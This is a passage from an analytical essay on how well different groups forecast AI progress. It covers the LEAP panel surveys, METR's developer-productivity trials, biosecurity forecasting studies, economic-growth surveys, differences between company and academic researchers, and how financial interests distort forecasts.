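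Some of LEAP's open questions should be more revealing, because the groups disagree about them and progress could easily be slow. One is about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027. That share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 7% for experts, 5% for the public and 2% for superforecasters. One panelist, who expected fast growth, calculated from the expansion plans of Waymo, the leading operator, that its cars would provide about 1.4% of trips by January 2028. If that estimate is right and other companies add little to it, the superforecasters will have been much closer than the experts.

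## Which kind of expertise helps with which question about AI?

To predict how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide, a forecaster needs to know about AI, but also how fast companies can build the cars, which cities will allow them and what passengers will pay.

Questions about AI fall roughly into five kinds. When a company releases a model that solves hard programming problems, for example, people may want to know how the next model will score on a benchmark, whether this one will save working programmers time, how it will affect the economy, whether someone could use it for a specific harm such as making a dangerous virus, and how governments will respond. Someone can know a lot about one of these questions and almost nothing about the others.

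Benchmark scores depend on how fast models are improving, which methods researchers are about to try, and how the test works. People who train models know most about the methods, while the test's writers are most familiar with its quirks. AI experts had their clearest lead over superforecasters on benchmark questions in 2022, but most of that lead was gone by 2025.

### Usefulness in real work

Whether AI helps people at work depends on many things benchmarks don't measure, such as how well they already know the job and how long it takes to check the AI's output. AI researchers know the tool, workers know the job, and economists know how earlier tools changed other jobs. All three groups forecast the result of the same experiment in 2025, and all three got the direction of the effect wrong.

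*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, which the researchers ran for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Since the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, a difference in average time should come from the AI and not from the choice of task. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models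 at the time.

Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. The experts received a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
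| Developers, beforehand | −24% | 43 points |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 39 points |
| Simple baseline: no difference | 0% | 19 points |
| Result | +19% | |

The developers' forecasts were closer than those of either group of experts, but a forecast that AI would make no difference would have been more accurate than any of them. The experts may have relied on earlier research. In two experiments with artificial programming tasks, AI had sped programmers up by 56% and 21%, and the experts' forecasts lie about halfway between those figures. But the tasks in the new study came from old projects with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards for new contributions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

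The developers' estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also tell which tasks suited AI, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, even after finishing the tasks. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken, so even years of practice give no feedback on whether AI saves time.

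The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues think AI could well save time on newer projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considered people's poor judgement of their own speedup a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (plausible range: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both estimates of the speedup are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part for the same reason. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people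 choosier. It calls the new data unreliable but thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026.

So the 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025 and is not evidence that AI slows programmers down today. The machine-learning experts' forecast of a 38% cut now falls at the edge of the plausible range for the returning developers. These experts may have been right about where the tools were heading but expected the gains too soon, which would be the opposite of their usual error on benchmarks.

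People still find it hard to judge their own speedup. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for quick extras, such as an interactive chart, that they would otherwise have skipped. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

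METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, though METR holds this view only weakly and also suggests that their work may suit AI less. If the first explanation is right, knowing how people misjudge these gains helps more than using the tools every day. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers and productivity researchers about these gains, rather than the people doing the work.

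### Specific dangers

Predicting whether AI will help someone cause an epidemic requires knowing what the models can do, how hard the laboratory work is for a beginner, who would want to try, and which safeguards would stop them. AI researchers know about the models, and virologists know about the laboratory work. Biosecurity specialists, who work on preventing the misuse of biology, know something about all four.

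The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory research. The participants forecast when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested AI performance and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Most of the experts had also placed the other capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040, and models had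 probably reached at least one of those too.

Knowledge of virology was evidently not enough to predict when AI would match a top team of virologists, because the date depended mostly on AI. The superforecasters also got the date wrong. But the experts' knowledge was more relevant to another question in the same study, how such a model would affect public safety. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Anyone who accepted both figures and then learned about o3 should have multiplied their estimate of the risk by up to five.

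The institute's next survey on the subject gives little sign that forecasters did this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 people later gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The comparison is loose because the sample was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that", since people may give a different answer once the condition has been met.

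The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of a laboratory trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one of two randomly assigned groups could also use AI models from summer 2025.

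| | Novices who would finish all three tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts came between the superforecasters and the virologists. The models made no statistically significant difference to whether the novices finished all three tasks.

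The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they expected 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, which was too high. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how often it went wrong when they were learning. Going by the medians, the virologists expected AI to add about 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' forecast of about 8. With only 17 virologists, the medians are uncertain, but the three groups stayed in the same order in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew.

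Biology specialists therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated its usefulness in a laboratory. Raising virologists' forecasts on the basis of the o3 result alone would have made their forecast of the trial even less accurate. It seems better to treat the written test as a benchmark question and the trial as a question about usefulness, even though both are about biological danger.

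### Effects on the economy

Economists know how technologies spread and what else affects growth, such as an ageing population, but they know less about what AI will be able to do. So when two people disagree about how AI will affect growth, it is useful to know whether they disagree about AI's capabilities or about the economics.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to find out. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much as LEAP had done. In the moderate scenario, for example, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. Respondents estimated the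 probability of each scenario, then forecast the American economy both without assuming any scenario and assuming each one in turn.

Economists, AI experts and superforecasters made almost identical overall forecasts for 2025–2029, of 2.4% to 2.5% growth a year. If AI progress was rapid, the median economist expected 3.3%, and the median AI expert and superforecaster both expected 3.7%. The groups differed more on 2045–2049, when economists expected 3.5% in the rapid scenario, superforecasters 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%.

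To see how the survey separates the two kinds of disagreement, let p be the chance of rapid progress. A forecaster's expected growth is then

p × growth if progress is rapid + (1 − p) × growth otherwise

Two forecasters can disagree about capabilities, meaning the probability p of rapid progress, or about its effects, meaning how fast the economy would grow with and without it. The middle half of the economists put p between 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress added about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so this disagreement changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points, and they differed by 0.7 or 0.8 points within each of the other scenarios.

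Karger and colleagues did this more formally by pooling the economists' forecasts and dividing up the variance, a measure of spread. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about capabilities for 0.3%. The remaining 84% or so is uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts. For the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050, the figures are 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for capabilities. This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote as concluding that the dispute was about the AI, not the economics.

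The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about effects. The economists disagreed widely about this, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so a rough calculation suggests that merging them misclassifies about 2% of the variance. With that corrected, disagreement about effects would still be several times larger, at about 14% of the variance compared with about 2% for disagreement about progress.

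Respondents may also have interpreted the same label differently. For example, some economists might have imagined a "rapid" world that only just fit the description, and others one that went far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think its effect was limited, because the written explanations were fairly consistent. They also say the survey may have missed the people in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress, so Cunningham could still be right about the public disagreement between those people and sceptical economists.

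The economists differed more among themselves than the groups differed from each other, so which economist one asks may matter more than whether one asks an economist or an AI expert. No outcomes are available yet to judge which economists were right.

### Political response

How governments will respond to AI depends on election results, court rulings, lobbying and how legislatures spend their time. Specialists in AI policy know which proposals have powerful backers. Superforecasters know less about the proposals, but of the five kinds of question, this is the only one that resembles those they became known for forecasting accurately.

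Karger and colleagues asked how likely the United States was to adopt each of six economic policies by the end of 2026. The economists' median answers ranged from under 1% for a universal basic income or a guaranteed government job to 15% for a huge federal programme of AI research. All the other groups also gave low probabilities. Over such a short period, a forecaster can do well just by knowing that most proposals fail, so we will probably learn little from these questions about who understands AI policy.

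Political forecasts are harder to separate from economic ones over longer periods. Many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make policies such as a basic income more likely, because more people would lose their jobs. The median economist, in turn, expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points by 2030. Political specialists and economists therefore each need a forecast from the other's field before answering.

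### Is it enough to ask a specialist about each part?

One solution is to split a big question into parts and give each part to the people who know it best. An AI researcher would estimate how likely models are to gain a certain capability, a virologist or an economist would estimate how likely a particular outcome is if they do, and someone would multiply the two probabilities. This is better than asking one person to estimate the whole thing, but it can fail in at least two ways.

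A specialist may not know what AI can already do. The biology experts were probably the right people to ask how dangerous a model with a virologist's skill would be, but they thought such a model was years away when it was only months away. Organisers can partly fix this by testing current models first and showing everyone the results. That would not have improved the forecasts in the developer trial, where the machine-learning experts presumably knew the models well and were still as far off as the economists.

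Other questions have no specialist because they span too many fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. An expert on language models knows only part of what this question covers, since such an event might involve a power grid, a financial market, a hospital or a weapon, and someone would have to decide whether AI had caused it.

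### From a capability to economic growth

An example with real numbers shows what else can go wrong with a chain of probabilities. Suppose someone wants to know whether American growth will average more than 3.4% a year in 2025–2029, about one percentage point above its recent rate, and takes each probability in the chain from a different group.

- **AI experts:** The chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 is 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study.
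- **Superforecasters:** They gave a 55% chance of at least moderate progress and a 12.6% chance of rapid progress. If progress is at least moderate, the chance that it is rapid is therefore 12.6/55, or about 23%. A generalist is a reasonable choice for this link because the rapid scenario covers everything from legal work to household robots.
- **Economists:** If progress is rapid, their pooled forecasts give about a 50% chance of growth above 3.4%.

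Multiplying the three gives

0.62 × 0.23 × 0.50 ≈ 0.07

It would be easy to report this as a 7% chance of fast growth, but it is only the chance of fast growth together with rapid AI progress. The economy could also grow that fast without it. The economists' pooled forecasts give about a 25% chance of growth above 3.4% overall, and they gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their chance of fast growth in the other scenarios must then be

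(0.25 − 0.14 × 0.50) / 0.86 ≈ 0.21

Adding this second route to the first gives 0.14 × 0.50 + 0.86 × 0.21, or about 25%. The possibility of rapid AI progress raises this total by only 0.14 × (0.50 − 0.21), or about 4 percentage points. The same estimates can therefore give 7%, 25% or 4 percentage points, depending on the question.

Disagreements about the separate probabilities can also compound, which the total doesn't show. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and fast growth an 80% chance if it happens, gets 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.21, or about 50%. Someone who disagreed only about the first number would get about 36%, and someone who disagreed only about the second would get about 29%.

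Combining the forecasts creates problems too. Respondents who departed from the written scenarios mostly imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The superforecasters' 23% may therefore be for a world with many capable robots, and the economists' 50% for a world with few. Multiplying them would then treat two different events as one. The dates also differ. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends a year earlier, so only progress made before then could affect the growth forecast. Each group could do its own part well without noticing either problem.

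Somebody therefore has to check the total, which doesn't require any knowledge of AI. The United States has not had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001, and most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 are close to 2%. The economists' pooled forecast, a 25% chance of growth above 3.4%, looks high in comparison. This is partly because Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges to show how much they disagreed, which makes extreme outcomes look more likely than a typical economist thinks they are. But the median economist's own range implies a chance of about 22%, so pooling explains only a little of the difference, and the rest comes from the economists' own forecasts.

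## Do company researchers and academics forecast differently?

People often assume that staff at AI companies expect faster progress than academics do. Public statements seem to support this. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP's spring 2026 survey gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that ever happens.

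Company leaders' views don't necessarily reflect those of company researchers, and academics disagree among themselves. Karger and colleagues cite two academic economists with very different estimates. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Anton Korinek modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, though that model assumes AGI has already arrived. Finding out whether employers influence forecasts requires asking many company researchers and many academics the same questions.

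### Were 32 differences out of 408 just chance?

Murphy and colleagues sorted LEAP's experts into computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy specialists. They compared every pair of groups on each forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a difference significant at the 5% level. They say this is similar to what chance would produce, and that it raises questions about the popular picture of sceptical economists and optimistic company staff. They add that small groups make real differences harder to detect.

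If none of the groups differed, about 5% of the 408 tests, or 20, would still be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, that number would have a standard deviation of √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The 32 significant results are 2.6 standard deviations above 20, and the chance of getting at least that many would be about 1%. On this calculation, Murphy and colleagues found evidence that the groups differ.

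The tests are not independent, though, because the same people answered many questions. A few unusually bullish economists could affect dozens of tests, and each group appears in three of the six pairs. Many of the 68 forecasts probably also share a question with other forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues compared experts with superforecasters, they tested the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles separately for each date. A question with two dates, such as the one about driverless cars, would then produce six forecasts and 36 tests. If the tests in each such cluster have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the number of significant results rises by a factor of 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 4.5, and its standard deviation rises to 9.3. The chance of 32 or more significant results is then about one in nine.

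The institute's reading is reasonable, but it depends on correlations that nobody has reported. A permutation test would avoid having to guess them. The analyst would keep each expert's answers together, shuffle the group labels at random, rerun all 408 tests and count the significant ones. After thousands of shuffles, the share that produced 32 or more would estimate the probability of getting that many by chance. It would also help to know which group gave the higher forecast in each of the 32 differences. If industry professionals did so in nearly all of those that involved them, that would be more interesting than a mix of directions.

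Experts and superforecasters differed significantly on about 30% of forecasts, with superforecasters usually expecting less progress. That comparison was only slightly more sensitive than the comparisons between expert groups. With 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, there is an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for two groups of 76. If the expert groups differed from each other as much as experts differ from superforecasters, roughly a quarter of the 408 tests between them should have been significant, but only 8% were. The four broad categories of experts therefore seem to make similar forecasts on most questions.

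### Who counts as industry

We can't learn much from this about the companies that build the most advanced systems, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked at other major AI developers or heavily funded AI firms, or had contributed to leading language models. The remaining 35 came from sources such as other panelists' recommendations and lists of published computer scientists.

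Many of the industry respondents have publication records like those of academics. Those with citation records had a median of 9,100 citations, more than the computer scientists' 7,100. The computer science group also included researchers at non-academic institutions, and only 54% of its members were professors. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing published researchers with each other.

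If the 20 people at leading companies expect faster progress but the other 56 industry respondents think like computer scientists, the industry average would move by only 20/76, or 26%, of the true gap. For example, the median expert predicted that AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of experts gave between 9% and 30%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between all 76 industry respondents and the 76 computer scientists, the average gap would have to be about 7 points. The 20 people at leading companies would then have to be about 27 points higher than the computer scientists, such as at 45% instead of 18%. Comparing those 20 directly with the computer scientists would give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points.

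Company staff were also the hardest to recruit. The institute's lists contained 1,640 people from industry, of whom 57 (3.5%) took part. The rate was 8.5% among computer scientists and economists and 11% among policy specialists. The institute weights its overall medians to correct for the shortage of people from top AI companies, but Murphy and colleagues did not weight the tests of group differences.

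Karger and colleagues also got few responses from industry in their survey on economic effects. They sent about 2,200 invitations to people in industry and received 30 completed surveys. They paid experts $100 an hour, which is probably less tempting to an engineer at a leading AI company than to a junior academic. They excluded three industry respondents who did not meet their criteria. Because only 27 were left, they grouped these with 25 policy researchers for most of the analysis.

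### What changed in later surveys

In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The table gives the median answers for 54 economists, 51 computer scientists, and a single group of 126 industry and policy specialists.

| | Economists | Computer scientists | Industry and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% | 23% |
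| Yearly growth in 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Yearly growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55% | 50% | 52% |

The top row gives the popular belief some support. Computer scientists, more than half of whom were professors when the panel began, thought rapid progress least likely, and the industry and policy group thought it most likely. By a rough calculation, the 8-point gap is about three times its standard error. However, people like to answer in round numbers, which makes medians jump. The groups' lower quartiles were 10% and 12%, and their upper quartiles were 25% and 30%, so the groups differed by less than 8 points across most of the distribution. Policy specialists also outnumbered industry professionals when the panel began, so they could account for much of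 the difference.

The other rows divide the experts differently. The computer scientists' forecasts of how rapid progress would affect the economy are closer to those of the industry and policy group than to those of the economists, although about four-fifths of the economists were professors too. A person's discipline seems to matter more here than whether they work at a university. Computer scientists may know better what such capable systems could do, or they may underestimate how long firms take to change. Nobody can tell yet, because no economy has experienced rapid progress as the survey defines it.

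Two samples of economists differed more in their forecasts than economists and company staff did within one sample. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, while the median economist in Karger and colleagues' own survey gave it 10%. Some of that gap may be due to timing, because their survey began in October 2025 and LEAP's ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026.

The institute's summaries of other recent surveys don't show whether company researchers and academics forecast differently, because they treat experts as one group. These include the spring 2026 survey on AGI and the late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Assuming the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 75% chance that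 it will do so by 2065. A modest difference between company researchers and academics would be hard to see against that 26-year range.

### Other surveys of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a 2025 report on the field's future. Most respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). People sometimes cite this as evidence of academic scepticism, since most respondents worked at universities, but the question didn't cover when AGI would arrive. Someone can doubt current methods and still expect AGI by 2035 because they expect researchers to find better ones. A company researcher working on those better methods might well give the same answer.

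Karger and colleagues cite a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which 2,778 AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at leading AI conferences, where both companies and universities present their work, so the median combines forecasts from both groups. Splitting the answers by employer would be useful, but it would still leave out company engineers who don't publish, who may know the most about how the latest systems perform.

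A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center suggests a clearer difference on risk. AI experts at universities were less confident than those at private companies that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This difference in trust may come from what the experts have seen of these companies, from loyalty to an employer, or both. Their answers can't be scored later as forecasts. Murphy and colleagues make a similar point about Pew's questions on AI's effects over the next twenty years, which don't define measurable outcomes.

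### How much is inside information worth?

Company researchers can see results from unreleased models, know how much computing power their teams will get, and hear which experiments have failed. For example, an OpenAI researcher who had already tried GPT-5.2 on hard programming problems would have had good reason to forecast a higher LiveCodeBench Pro score than LEAP's median expert did in late 2025. An Anthropic researcher who had used the company's Mythos model could have made a better guess about the METR time horizon in spring 2026 than someone who knew only the published figure.

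A simple calculation shows how fast the value of such information should fade. Suppose that surprises in AI progress are independent from month to month and about equally large, and that insiders see results six months early. They then know what happened in the first six months of the forecast period, while outsiders don't. If uncertainty is measured as variance, the share of it that this knowledge removes is

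length of the lead / length of the forecast

Insiders' six-month lead covers 50% of a one-year forecast, 10% of a five-year forecast, and about 3% of a fifteen-year forecast. Their advantage would be larger if they had seen a new method that permanently changed the trend, because that discovery would affect every later year. But an ordinary six-month lead could hardly justify expecting AGI twenty years earlier than academics do.

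A company researcher's information is also narrow. An OpenAI employee may know a great deal about OpenAI's next model but have no inside information about Google's, and many forecasting questions are about the best system from any company.

Academics can rarely afford experiments as large as those companies run. But they can follow several lines of research, including ones that companies have dropped, and they can more easily say in public that a popular approach is failing. They also work in many separate places, so their mistakes are probably less alike than those of company colleagues who see the same internal data and talk regularly.

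Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If 20 people's errors have a correlation of r, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of 20/(1 + 19r) independent people of the same ability. For example, 20 company researchers with a correlation of 0.5 would be about as accurate as 1.9 independent forecasters, while 20 academics with a correlation of 0.2 would be about as accurate as 4.2. These correlations are only illustrative, but they show that a large group of company researchers could be less accurate than a large group of academics even if the typical company researcher were more accurate than the typical academic.

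### Information or group belief?

Colleagues who work together can come to share an expectation that goes beyond their evidence, in a university department as easily as in a company. Company researchers also have money at stake, which could push their forecasts in the same direction. A gap between the two groups' forecasts would therefore not prove that company researchers know more.

If company researchers have better information, their advantage should be largest on questions about the next few months and about their own employer. For example, OpenAI's researchers should beat academics clearly on OpenAI's next model, by less on Anthropic's, and hardly at all on AI in 2040. If company researchers instead share a belief in fast progress, their forecasts would be higher than the academics' for every company and every date, and the gap would perhaps be largest on distant questions, where there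 is less evidence to constrain forecasts.

Inside information should also sometimes make company researchers more pessimistic. Someone who knows that a large training run went badly should forecast a lower score than outsiders do. If company researchers never forecast less progress than academics, even on questions where progress turned out to be disappointing, optimism is a more likely explanation than inside information.

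A third approach is to compare the two groups' forecasts before and after a model release. Suppose company researchers forecast 40% on some benchmark while academics forecast 25%, and the company then releases a model that its researchers had already seen. If the academics raise their forecasts for later dates to about what the company researchers had said earlier, the original gap probably came from early access. If both groups have used the model for months and still disagree, they must be interpreting the same evidence differently. LEAP repeats some questions to the same people, so its data could support this check, provided that enough people from leading companies stay on the panel. The forecasts would also have to turn out accurate, because academics might converge with company researchers only by following the public mood.

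It would be even better to compare employees of one company who have used an unreleased model with those on other teams who haven't. The two groups are likely to have similar salaries, colleagues and general views about AI, so if they forecast the model's benchmark scores differently, the difference is probably due to information. Companies could avoid revealing secrets by running this test privately and publishing the forecasts after the model's release.

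### Company and university experts on energy

Researchers have studied employers' influence on forecasts for longer in energy technology than in AI. Verdolini and colleagues (2018) reviewed surveys in which experts estimate the future cost of technologies such as solar panels, nuclear power and carbon capture. The experts work at companies, universities and public bodies, so researchers can compare their answers by type of employer.

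Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017) combined data from several such surveys and looked at how confident the experts were. Experts from private companies generally gave narrower ranges than those from universities and the public sector, although the effect varied by technology. The narrower ranges may be justified if company experts know their costs better, or they may reflect overconfidence. One can't tell which until the costs are known.

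In an earlier study of nuclear power, the same three researchers found that industry experts were more pessimistic than academics and expected higher costs. People who build reactors have first-hand experience of delays and overruns, which could explain their caution. The closest equivalent in AI may be staff who install AI systems for hospitals or banks, who might expect slower adoption than a professor who studies the models.

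LEAP could test for the same difference in confidence, because its panelists usually give ranges as well as medians. About half of outcomes should fall between a panelist's 25% and 75% values. If only 30% do for company researchers and 45% for academics, the company researchers have been more overconfident than the academics, even if their median forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

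## Do money and careers distort forecasts about AI?

Industry experts forecast higher costs for nuclear power than academics did, which their employers would hardly have wanted to advertise. So a stake in a technology doesn't always make people optimistic about it. But almost everyone who forecasts AI for a living gains or loses from what they say, and research on stock analysts and economists shows that such interests can greatly distort published forecasts.

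### Who gains from which forecast

Leaders of AI companies have to persuade investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and persuade engineers to join them instead of a rival. Both are easier if people believe success is near. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, an anonymous website that tracks AI predictions, calls the leaders' forecasts marketing. Missed deadlines can damage a leader's credibility, but probably less than a failed funding round would.

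A professor who has spent twenty years on methods other than large language models has a reason to expect language models to stall, because he or she would lose standing, and perhaps grants, if they turned out to be enough. A professor whose laboratory depends on grants for language models has a reason to expect them to keep improving.

Safety organisations find it easier to raise money when donors think dangerous AI is close, but their staff's forecasts don't always support that view. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt Anthropic's official forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, the estimated length of task that AI could complete about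 half the time had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

Commentators' careers can come to depend on a position. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their essay on this view quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They have renamed their newsletter after the essay and are turning it into a book. They are open about all this, but they would now have a lot to lose by changing their minds, as would people who are famous for predicting that AGI will arrive soon.

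Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it loses business if AI systems forecast as well as people. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the human scores date from 2024, and that with so many AI systems taking the test, one will eventually win by luck. Both objections are fair, but the company also called superforecasters "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on one kind of question, where they scored 0.40 and the AI system scored 0.59 (lower is better). It could equally have said that the superforecasters' score was a third lower.

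Funders of forecasting studies have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019 and later scored them itself. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers (Open Philanthropy, 2023). OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which LEAP's panel and the AI Digest respondents made forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Ideally, a company with so much at stake would not have the answers, though having them doesn't mean that OpenAI used them to raise its scores.

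### Lying, believing and getting promoted

Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI will arrive in two years. She may expect it in ten, but say two because investors are listening. She may sincerely expect it in two, but only because years of pitching the company have made that belief comfortable. Or she may have expected AGI to come soon since long before she had any money at stake, and investors backed her over more cautious founders for that reason.

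The public hears the same sentence in all three cases. An anonymous survey could reveal that she privately expects ten years, but if she sincerely believes what she says in public, her answer would be the same. To find out whether money changed people's beliefs, researchers could compare their forecasts before and after they joined a company or received shares. If investors and boards pick optimists to lead a company, its leaders will be more optimistic than its middle ranks, even if nobody's forecast changes. Hiring can have a similar effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them.

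### What happened to stock analysts

When an investment bank takes a company public, selling its shares to investors for the first time, it earns large fees from the company. The bank also employs analysts who tell clients which shares to buy, so these analysts have a reason to praise the company's shares. But they have also studied the company closely, so they may know more about it than other analysts do. People make the same two points about staff at AI companies.

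Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), tested which effect was stronger, using 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares did 5% worse than the market on average in the year after a "buy" recommendation from the bank that had sold them, but 13% better after one from another bank. Differences in skill between banks can't explain this, because 12 of the 14 banks they examined gave better advice on other banks' clients than on their own. If a bank's ties made no difference, a result this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time.

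The analysts with ties also tended to recommend shares that had fallen over the previous month, while others recommended shares that had risen. This looks like a deliberate attempt to support the price, but someone who sincerely valued a share at $18 might also think it a bargain at $14. Companies may also choose banks that already think highly of them. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether the bias was deliberate or reflected a sincere high opinion. Twenty-three said it was deliberate, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Their view deserves some weight, especially because those bankers were admitting something unflattering about their own trade, but they were guessing at other people's motives.

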